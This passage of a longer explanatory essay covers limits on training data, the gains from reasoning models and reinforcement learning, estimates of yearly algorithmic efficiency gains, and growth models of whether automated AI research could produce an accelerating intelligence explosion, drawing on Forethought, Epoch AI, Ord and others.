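Most of the corpora that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same web archive. Choosing better pages from a fixed stock must eventually stop helping, and strict selection leaves too little text for the largest models. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used filtered corpus, has about 3.8 trillion tokens, but under Chinchilla scaling a model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion. Developers can repeat the text, but the benefit falls off after about four passes. Better data may have been the largest source of gains since the Transformer, and these limits are a concrete case of the argument that easy improvements run out.

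Greenblatt drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same experiment. Automated researchers could improve data by trial and error, training models on different selections and keeping whichever works best. Epoch AI adds that progress from data may depend less on growing training compute than progress from scale-dependent algorithms does. But the best data filter for a small model can be far too strict for a large one, so experiments on small models alone could mislead the researchers.

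Synthetic data could extend the stock of training data, but producing it takes computing power, so progress in data also depends partly on chips. According to the news site Transformer, some people guess that AI companies use around 20% of their compute to generate data. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and they see its effectiveness as a crucial open question.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that once AI does most AI research, the quantity of data is unlikely to be a serious limit, because software progress reduces the compute and data needed to reach a given ability. Improving the quality of data is harder. So far, developers have mostly raised it towards the level of the best human experts, by filtering data or paying those experts. To go further, AI systems would have to create better examples than any that exist, by thinking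 for longer or practising on tasks with checkable answers.

A third problem is that training data doesn't cover newly invented methods. Today's models have learned about the Transformer from millions of explanations and programs written by people. When an AI system invents a new method, no such material exists, and current models learn poorly from a handful of papers. Forethought calls this problem a "paradigm tax".

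Forethought thinks these data problems would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If data problems make each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long. This conclusion depends on the delay staying roughly proportional to each advance's original length. If data problems didn't delay the first advance but doubled the time for the second and quadrupled it for the third, all three would take 12 months and progress would not accelerate.

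Forethought argues that the difficulty should be about the same at every step beyond human level, but has no measurements of it. It notes that data in many fields is already close to expert level. If progress there has not slowed, the effect is probably small. It also accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the earlier stage, in which AI catches up with human researchers.

Four months earlier, Reed (2026) was more sceptical, arguing in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the necessary data does not exist for most tasks. The internet is full of advice about running a company but has few step-by-step records of anyone doing so, and learning from the advice is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. A more efficient learning method cannot help if there is nothing relevant to learn from. Simulations may not help either, because an AI system cannot easily tell whether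 success in them carries over to the real task. Reed notes that even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that one benchmark's automatic graders accept.

Most of Reed's argument concerns work outside AI companies, and he treats coding as an exception because the written code is the work itself. But he told Transformer that AI research also depends on experience that isn't written down, such as how to judge which experiments are worthwhile and how to run huge computing clusters. He expects collecting that experience to take months or years. Forethought's answer to this kind of objection is that AI companies can study their own research directly and create data for whatever their models do badly.

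Forethought and Reed also disagree about whether a learning method developed inside a data centre would work elsewhere. AlphaZero's training method worked for both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess cannot play Go, and Forethought expects better learning methods to transfer in the same way. Reed doubts that researchers could recognise a good general method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Forethought suggests developing methods on coding and maths, then trying them on unfamiliar tasks such as accounting software and video games. Success would answer part of Reed's objection, but it would be weaker evidence that the methods work in markets and politics, where nobody knows whether a decision was good until other people have responded to it.

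## Reasoning models as a second large improvement

OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. It did far better than GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, on hard maths and science questions, although it probably took less than 20% more compute to train. The gain came from a new stage of training and from the much longer answers that this stage made useful. o1 is a counterexample to the idea that progress should have slowed after the Transformer, because it came seven years later and little of its improvement came from a larger training run.

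### Learning from checkable answers

A language model first learns to imitate text, in a stage called pretraining. To make a reasoning model, developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program checks the results. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up, in which the model writes 16 solutions to each maths problem. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0. The training program subtracts the average of the 16 scores from each score. If four solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. The program then makes the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong solutions less likely.

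Training makes the habits that lead to right answers more common, including writing out many intermediate steps before answering, so nobody has to show the model which steps to take.

This method needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. If all 16 solutions are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model with random parameters would almost never write a correct proof or program. AlphaZero could start from random play because chess offers only a few dozen legal moves at a time and every game produces a result.

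Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to measure how much the starting model matters. They pretrained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, gave them examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was right. Models with a lower loss after pretraining almost always did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more games improved faster. A billion-parameter model trained on maths texts showed a similar pattern.

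As the compute budget for a 20-million-parameter model grew, the best share to use for reinforcement learning rather than pretraining rose from 5% to 32%. Reasoning training may therefore illustrate Forethought's suggestion that some ideas become useful only once developers have enough compute. The same technique would probably have achieved little on the language models of 2018.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. In the larger chess models, it greatly increased the share of puzzles solved on a single attempt but hardly changed the share solved at least once in 16 attempts. That suggests the models mostly became better at choosing moves they already sometimes found. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning also made some very unlikely correct moves more likely, but in other cases it reinforced a wrong move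 the model already favoured. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) notes that studies reporting new abilities made different changes, such as training for longer or adding solutions from outside the model. If reinforcement learning mainly brings out what pretraining has taught, its gains will run out unless pretraining also improves.

### The size of the first gain

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimated how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and training compute of earlier models in the same family, then read off the compute corresponding to the reasoning model's score. By their estimate, o1 did as well on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, as GPT-4o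 would have with about nine times as much pretraining compute.

Their estimates for several OpenAI and Anthropic models ranged from no gain to 100-fold, with a central value of about tenfold. They thought this was plausibly a larger improvement than the Transformer, at least on the three maths and science benchmarks they used. Tenfold is more than the older estimate of 7.2-fold for the Transformer, but less than the 352-fold that Gundlach and colleagues calculated at 2023 compute levels. The comparison is loose because the Transformer estimates are based on loss and this one is based on benchmark scores.

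The gain was also uneven. On about 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection, reasoning models did no better than comparable ordinary models. They barely improved at writing fiction or at guessing where somebody took a photograph. On most of the other benchmarks, they gained more than five percentage points.

Reasoning models cost more to run because they generate more text. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with its extended reasoning switched off, and switching it on multiplied the output by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg attributed about half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the training and half to the extended reasoning. If the total gain is tenfold, each contributes roughly a factor of three.

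The philosopher Toby Ord attributes less of the improvement to the training in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025). He used the same data but compared the two models at equal answer lengths, and found that the training alone produced only a small improvement. They probably disagree partly because Ho and Berg's "training" half includes the effect of answers two to three times longer. By Ord's rough figures, the first reasoning models cost about 1% more to train but 30 times more to run.

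Ho and Berg also had to guess which models to compare. They assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Any other improvements between the two would inflate the estimate. Better pretraining methods within the older model family would lower it, because they make extra compute look more effective than it was.

### Whether progress sped up

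Progress sped up, rather than making a single tenfold jump and then continuing at its old rate or slowing. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains the method behind the index. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts the model's score as

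score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is again an S-shaped curve and α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the method can place easy old benchmarks and hard new ones on one scale.

Two straight lines fitted to the best models' capabilities gave a similar result, with growth 1.95 times faster after April 2024. This is weak evidence on its own, because the method detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average even in artificial data that had none. The break also comes five months before o1's release, although a jump in late 2024 could make the estimated date earlier if the two lines have to meet.

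Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a more demanding test. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, a combined maths index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark for writing machine-learning code. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and one used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models.

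The analysis fitted every curve to the early data only, predicted results up to six months ahead and recorded the errors. It then added one more data point and repeated the process. A flexible curve can fit past results closely and still predict badly, so this test guards against mistaking random variation for acceleration. The analysis also dropped individual points to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

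On three of the four measures, progress had clearly accelerated. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across these three, with a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. This counts strongly against the view that no large gains were left after the Transformer. It also suggests that a second large improvement sped up later progress, in addition to causing the initial jump.

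Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well as two straight lines. Two straight lines would mean that progress sped up once and then held a steady pace, whereas an exponential curve would mean that it keeps accelerating. The data could not show which was right, so they support continued rapid progress more than the strong form of the compounding view.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the tasks that companies have emphasised in reinforcement learning. But only about a year of WeirdML data came from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover maths and programming, where programs can check the answers.

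The timing doesn't prove that reasoning training caused all of the acceleration, because companies began using more reinforcement learning, longer answers and more compute per answer within the same few months. Acceleration from AI-assisted research is a separate possibility, and the main evidence for it comes from Anthropic in 2026.

### Sixfold or sixtyfold a year

Estimates of efficiency for this later period are higher than the threefold a year that Ho and colleagues found for pretraining up to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* starts from the equation

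C = k × log(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k as 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, comparing only models trained in the same way. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by k and taking the exponential gives a roughly sixfold annual fall in the compute needed for a given capability.

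The result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations imply fourfold or fivefold progress a year, but Llama 3.1 implies about 20-fold. The full range is 1- to 50-fold.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made much higher estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Frontier progress is how quickly better methods would improve the best models at a given rate of compute growth. Catch-up can be faster because developers can distil the original model, or work with more confidence once somebody has shown that the result is possible. Frontier progress matters more to the slowdown claim, since distillation does little for the best models.

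Scher divided models released from 2023 to 2025 into levels by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level, he identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold each year by the median of these lines, and about 60-fold by an average that he weighted using his own judgement.

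| Estimate | Fall in training compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | 6-fold | 1- to 50-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most efficient models | 9-fold | 3- to 40-fold |
| Scher, median of levels | 16-fold | not given |
| Scher, weighted average | about 60-fold | not given |
| Scher, overall expectation | 20-fold | 2- to 200-fold |

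A commenter objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers had apparently made up for weaker methods with huge amounts of compute, so later models could match them with much less compute and without much real progress. Scher removed both models and again got a median of 16-fold, with an average of 44-fold. The commenter then withdrew the claim but still thought the estimate was too high.

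The higher figure still depends on very little data. At one level, Scher's line implies a 30,000-fold fall in compute per year, based on models released over about seven months. Leaving out that level and keeping his other weights would reduce the average to about 25-fold, so the median is the safer estimate of catch-up progress.

Reasoning models also look more efficient when only training compute is counted. One of Scher's checks compares two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, performed better than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to use because it wrote many more tokens per answer.

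None of these estimates shows that researchers are finding ideas faster than before 2023. The earlier figure measures loss and leaves out everything after pretraining. One large improvement could also explain much of the difference. A tenfold gain spread over two years multiplies each year's progress by about 3.2. If the existing trend stayed at threefold a year, total progress would be nearly tenfold a year until the new method's gains ran out.

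### The returns to more reinforcement learning

Progress remained fast through 2025. The best model on the Capabilities Index scored 142.3 in December 2024, 148.8 the following June and 154.0 in November, according to Epoch AI. The top score rose about one point a month in both periods, compared with about half a point a month between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and May 2024. The scores are uncertain by several points, but they show no sign of a slowdown after o1.

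Developers were also adding reinforcement-learning compute quickly, from a small base. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase between o1 and its successor o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, reasoning training in 2025 typically took 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations, while the largest training runs took over 10²⁶.

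The compute used for reasoning training cannot keep growing this fast for long. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* predicted that reasoning training might use as much compute as the largest training runs within about a year. After that, its compute could grow only as fast as training compute in general, or roughly fourfold a year.

Ord explained why further gains might require much more compute. On OpenAI's published charts, raising a score on a maths contest from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much compute per answer, or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require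 a million times as much reinforcement learning, which no company could afford.

A new method gives a large gain, developers extend it with little compute because they had barely used it before, and then each further step requires far more compute. This pattern is the closest match to the slowdown claim in the history of reasoning models.

But Ord's calculation assumes that the methods stay the same. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that he read the slopes from a few points on charts with little detail, and that better training methods have probably made reinforcement learning more efficient since o3. It also estimates that the cost of using a model with a given ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. Eight months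 later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost.

### Separating compute from better methods

Khatri and colleagues provide the best public evidence on how much better methods matter. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training models with different versions of reinforcement learning, mostly on maths problems. For a given model and set of problems, they fitted the curve

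R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of solutions that are correct after C units of compute, and R₀ is the starting share. A is the ceiling on R, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the value for the paper's best recipe, the model has made 50% of the gain at M, 80% at twice M, 94% at four times M and 98% at eight times M, after which more compute adds almost nothing.

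Some changes in method raised this ceiling, A. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. If the fitted curve is right, no amount of extra training with the older method would have reached 0.61. Other changes, such as rescaling the rewards differently, mainly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. They predicted the results of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its first half, and the results closely followed the prediction. Removing one component at a time usually changed the ceiling very little. The improvements overlapped, much as the components of a modern Transformer did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

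Developers can also raise the best performance that reinforcement learning can reach by starting with a better model. A larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the final performance of an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute the smaller model used. Longer answers and larger batches of problems slowed training at first but gave better results in the end. Like the Transformer, these changes help developers more when they have more compute.

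Reasoning models can therefore keep improving after one model reaches its ceiling on one set of problems, because companies can train better base models, write harder problems and improve the training method. Companies have not published enough to show how much each of these contributed after o1, so outsiders cannot tell whether progress would have slowed if reinforcement-learning compute had stayed constant.

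Short runs cannot settle the question either. Most of Shen and colleagues' chess runs ended before performance levelled off, and a straight line fitted them well: each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added about the same number of points. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows mathematically that a straight line and an S-shaped curve can both closely fit the same stretch of training, so performance that rises steadily over a limited range could still level off just beyond it.

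By late 2026, developers had found another way to extend the gains. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some newer models keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they used on any one task in training. He expects this to improve further as models get better at managing long records of their work and at dividing tasks among several agents. The method still yields gains, but they require more compute every time somebody uses the model.

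The gains have also spread slowly to some tasks with checkable results. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay of June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel notes that a program can easily check whether an AI agent has ordered the right item from a website. But while a developer can run a thousand copies of a programming task, it cannot send a thousand agents through the same checkout on Amazon. It can build imitation websites instead, but this takes a great deal of human work. Progress on such tasks may depend less on chips or new algorithms than on how quickly developers can create places for models to practise.

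## How a self-improving loop speeds up or slows down

People did most of the research behind reasoning models, as they had for the Transformer and AlexNet. Once AI systems do the research, better software also increases research capacity, because the same chips can run more AI researchers or more capable ones. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, March 2025) examines whether this feedback could keep accelerating progress with a fixed stock of chips. In the paper's model, the answer depends mainly on r, the returns to research.

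### The growth equation

The model comes from economics. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Applied to AI software, it is

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × L^λ

A is the efficiency of the software, L is the amount of research labour and θ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = θ × L^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff raises the pace only 1.5-fold, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling efficiency halves the pace for the same staff.

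With a fixed human staff, L stays the same while A rises, so progress slows whenever β is above zero. AI researchers change this. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many of them on the same chips, so L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with a multiple of A gives

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller, it falls. Since r = λ/β, progress accelerates when r is above 1, slows when r is below 1 and keeps a steady pace when r is exactly 1. The threshold works like the one for k in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile.

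Suppose λ is 1, the stock of chips is fixed and efficiency is doubling every 6 months at the start:

| r | β | Doubling time after a tenfold gain | Time to a tenfold gain | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 60 months | 78 months | 71 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.9 months | 12 months | 16 months |

The r = 0.5 case is the predicted slowdown. A large first gain can occur in any of the three cases, because it changes the starting pace but not r. If automation initially made research eight times faster, the doubling time would fall from 6 months to about three weeks. With r = 0.5, it would then lengthen to 7.5 months after a tenfold gain, which is slower than before AI took over the research.

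The equation also shows when progress would depend on the supply of chips. If the number of chips running AI researchers grows, L rises with the chips as well as with A. For r below 1, efficiency then settles into steady growth:

growth rate of efficiency = r/(1−r) × growth rate of chips

With r = 0.5, efficiency eventually grows as fast as the chips do. That matches the third part of the slowdown claim, but the pace need not be slow. If the chips triple every year, efficiency eventually triples every year too.

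### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from the history of human research. When research effort (L) grows at a steady rate, the pace of progress is constant only if A^β rises as fast as L^λ, which means that efficiency (A) grows r times as fast as L. A quick estimate of r is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

The quick method can be badly wrong. Erdil and colleagues applied it to the chess engine Stockfish, whose efficiency grew by 55% a year while the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23% a year, a ratio of 2.4. A fuller statistical model, fitted to 255 measurements of the engine's strength between 2013 and 2024, gave 0.83. A self-improving loop would speed up at 2.4 but slow down at 0.83.

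| Field | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Image recognition | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |

The ranges for the first four fields are 90% intervals, and three of them include 1. Stockfish has the best data, but even there Erdil and colleagues could not rule out an r of 1. They measured effort by the number of tests run, which reflects computing power as well as the developers' work.

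The estimates straddle 1 partly because of the method. For each of the first four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only a single average rate of progress, which cannot determine both λ and β. They therefore began with a very broad prior distribution for r, with a median of exactly 1 and a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5, and updated it. The data narrowed the distribution a great deal and moved the estimate for SAT solvers well above 1, but the other estimates remain fairly close to the prior median.

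More recent figures are similar. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one as low as 0.38.

These estimates are also a slightly imperfect fit for the loop because, as Chan and colleagues point out, they are based on the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to use one. More efficient training produces a more capable model from the same chips, but nobody knows how many extra researchers that improvement is equivalent to. A huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to do the work of one genius, in which case gains in capability would matter more than they do in the model of the loop.

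### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

The best-known evidence that research yields are declining is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

This implies a high r, although people often cite it as a warning about AI. An 18-fold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings, and chip density doubled about 21 times in the same period. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of density, so r was roughly 5 even though ideas became much harder to find. If chips had designed their own successors without needing new factories, that rate would have been more than enough for acceleration. The figure is somewhat too high for AI because, as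 Chan and colleagues note, Bloom's measure of research effort includes spending on equipment. An estimate for labour alone would be lower.

Returns to research look far lower in the wider economy. Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year while research effort grew by 5.15%, and Bloom's team estimated r at about 0.32. If AI software had similar returns, a self-improving loop would slow down sharply.

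That figure is uncertain. Erdil and colleagues re-analysed the data and got a similar r of about 0.25, assuming that more research speeds up productivity growth at all, but they could not confirm that assumption. Productivity and research effort both rose so smoothly that 67 years of data carry about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. A model in which research effort had no effect on productivity fitted almost as well (p = 0.13). The same objection applies to some extent to Moore's law, where critics have argued that the result depends on whose research one counts.

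### How the measured pace of past progress changes r

Epoch AI credits Eth and Davidson with pointing out that the threefold yearly gain behind many estimates of r is probably too low. If the true figure is tenfold and research effort grew as before, efficiency doubled 3.3 times a year instead of 1.6, so the quick method gives an r about twice as high. Epoch AI expects an even larger increase, but adds that progress may have been slower before companies began training reasoning models. In that case, the tenfold rate should not be compared with the growth of research effort over earlier years.

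Crediting part of the efficiency gain to training compute has the opposite effect and lowers the estimate of r. Suppose efficiency rises tenfold in a year while research effort doubles. If research caused all of the gain, r is 3.3. If a factor of five came from using existing methods in larger training runs, research contributed only a factor of two, and r is 1. Gundlach and colleagues measured scale-dependent gains of this kind.

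A correction of this size can decide the outcome, as Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) shows. It starts from image recognition and adjusts r in five steps:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
| Add gains made after the initial training, as with reasoning models | 4 |
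| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer gain access to larger scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI takes over the research, by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The adjustment for hardware scale multiplies r by 9/16, the ratio of Erdil and Besiroglu's doubling time for image recognition to Hernandez and Brown's. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate is very uncertain, so the two doubling times may not really differ. But Forethought's later comparison of language models with growing and fixed compute supports a correction of about the same size.

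Any one of these steps could move the result across the threshold. Without the doubling for more capable researchers, and with the other adjustments kept in proportion, the final r would be about 0.6. Without the correction for hardware scale, it would be about 2.1. The doubling is based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. A median of 1.2 is therefore weak evidence that progress would accelerate. Forethought also treats it as weak evidence, giving r a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a probability of about 60% of starting above 1.

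### Forethought's simulations

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates what happens after AI fully automates AI research. It assumes that a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. It also assumes that the stock of chips stays fixed.

With Forethought's central assumptions, thinking 30 times as fast raises the pace of progress 5.5-fold and having 30 times as many researchers raises it another 2.8-fold, for a total of about 15. The total is well below 900 (30 times 30) because experiments still need compute and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers range from 10 to 28. Forethought used a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest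 improvements.

The simulations also vary r, the distance to the limits of software and the effect of extra labour on the pace. They produced these probabilities:

| Amount of ordinary AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Ordinary progress includes the effect of growing compute, which Forethought assumes has produced half of it. Achieving three years of ordinary progress in one year therefore requires six years' worth of software progress.

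In the central case, most of the speed comes from the initial jump. With r at 1.2 and Forethought's other median values, each doubling of software takes about 97% as long as the one before. Forethought also assumes that r falls steadily as software approaches its limits. After a roughly 70-fold gain in training efficiency, r drops below 1 and progress starts to slow.

Even if progress slows from such a high starting speed, it could stay fast enough to make AI far more capable within two years. Suppose software had been doubling every 3 months, automation makes progress eight times faster, and r is 0.6. The first doubling then takes 11 days, and each later one takes 15% longer than the one before. If r stays at 0.6, the pace returns to one doubling every 3 months after about a year and a half. By then software has doubled 15 times, compared with 6 times at the old pace.

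A writer in Epoch AI's newsletter is more sceptical. He gave about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, or five years of ordinary progress at Forethought's rate of tenfold a year. He expects AI to speed up its own development but thinks that limits on compute will be strong. The simulations account for these limits only in a simple way, by assuming that extra labour can always make up for some of the missing compute, which is itself disputed.

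### How quickly the loop could accelerate

r shows whether the loop speeds up, but how quickly it speeds up depends on the difference between λ and β. Chan and colleagues average the estimates for their three subfields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months. At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's rate takes five weeks.

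Chan and colleagues' r is 1.39, not much higher than Forethought's 1.2, yet their acceleration is far stronger. Much of the difference comes from their λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster. That is hard to reconcile with the duplicated effort they list as an obstacle. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, which Forethought uses before allowing for compute, the same tenfold acceleration would take about three years. The data hardly constrain λ. For image recognition, Erdil and colleagues give it a 90% interval of 0.29 to 6.0.

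Chan and colleagues leave out the initial jump from automation, which would shorten both of these times, and limits on compute and data, which would lengthen them. Their paper is not an independent check on Eth and Davidson's model, because both are among its authors, along with prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

The equation also assumes that an improvement starts helping research as soon as someone finds it. Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), examines what changes when each trip around the loop takes time. With r above 1, the standard equation predicts that efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date (after 17 months in the example with r = 2). Ord shows that this is possible only if the time per trip shrinks towards zero. If training and deploying each new generation always takes three months, and the gains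 are 2-fold, then 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold, efficiency grows very fast but stays finite at every date.

Nobody expects infinite efficiency, so the practical question is how short each cycle of self-improvement can become. Large training runs now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, although companies can also improve a model after its initial training. When Forethought changed its simulation so that AI developers use part of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs, the main result hardly changed. On Ord's account, the period of accelerating growth would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the cycle.

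Ord also objects that an equation for efficiency describes AI researchers becoming more numerous, not more intelligent. He regards the equation as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could work on making their successors smarter whenever that was the better use of their effort.

### The limits of efficiency

However high r is at first, software cannot improve forever. For example, no program running on a pocket calculator will ever match a top scientist. The distance between current software and its limit determines how long acceleration could last, and that distance is among the least certain numbers in the model.

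*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* begins its estimate of how much more efficient AI training could become by comparing it with human learning. A human brain performs very roughly 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. If the first AI to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ operations to train, it is 10,000 times less efficient than a person, so matching human efficiency would be a gain of four orders of magnitude. Allowing for uncertainty, Forethought puts this gain at two to six orders of magnitude.

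People are not perfectly efficient learners either. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but receives only around a billion pieces of data in 30 years, by a crude count of one per second. Under Chinchilla scaling, a smaller network trained on much more data could do as well with 10 to 100,000 times less compute. Experts also spend most of their lives on things unrelated to their work, which suggests another efficiency gain of 3 to 10 times, and better teaching material might add a further factor of 3 to 300. Forethought then considers improvements to the brain's own methods. For example, signals in a brain travel slowly, and each connection can adjust only to what happens nearby. Together, these factors multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude.

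Forethought reduced the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains might overlap. Adding the two stages gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The reduction may be too small. When Gundlach and colleagues, and separately Patel and Han, combined improvements to language models, the total gain was much smaller than the product of the individual gains. Forethought's estimate multiplies seven factors that nobody has measured. Chinchilla scaling also may not apply to brains. Forethought notes that the total is much larger than any efficiency gain on record.

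Progress would slow sooner if efficiency started closer to its limit. Forethought assumes that r falls linearly with the logarithm of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after one-sixth of the distance, and progress begins to slow. Efficiency would by then have risen tenfold if the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away, or nearly 500-fold if it is 16. The researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett have argued that an explosion would not last beyond one order of magnitude, which matches the result for the nearer limit.

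### Naam's calculation

In September 2026 the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in a guest post on Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to do research autonomously at some point and to keep improving very quickly by the standards of other technologies. But he does not expect a sudden explosion without a major conceptual breakthrough.

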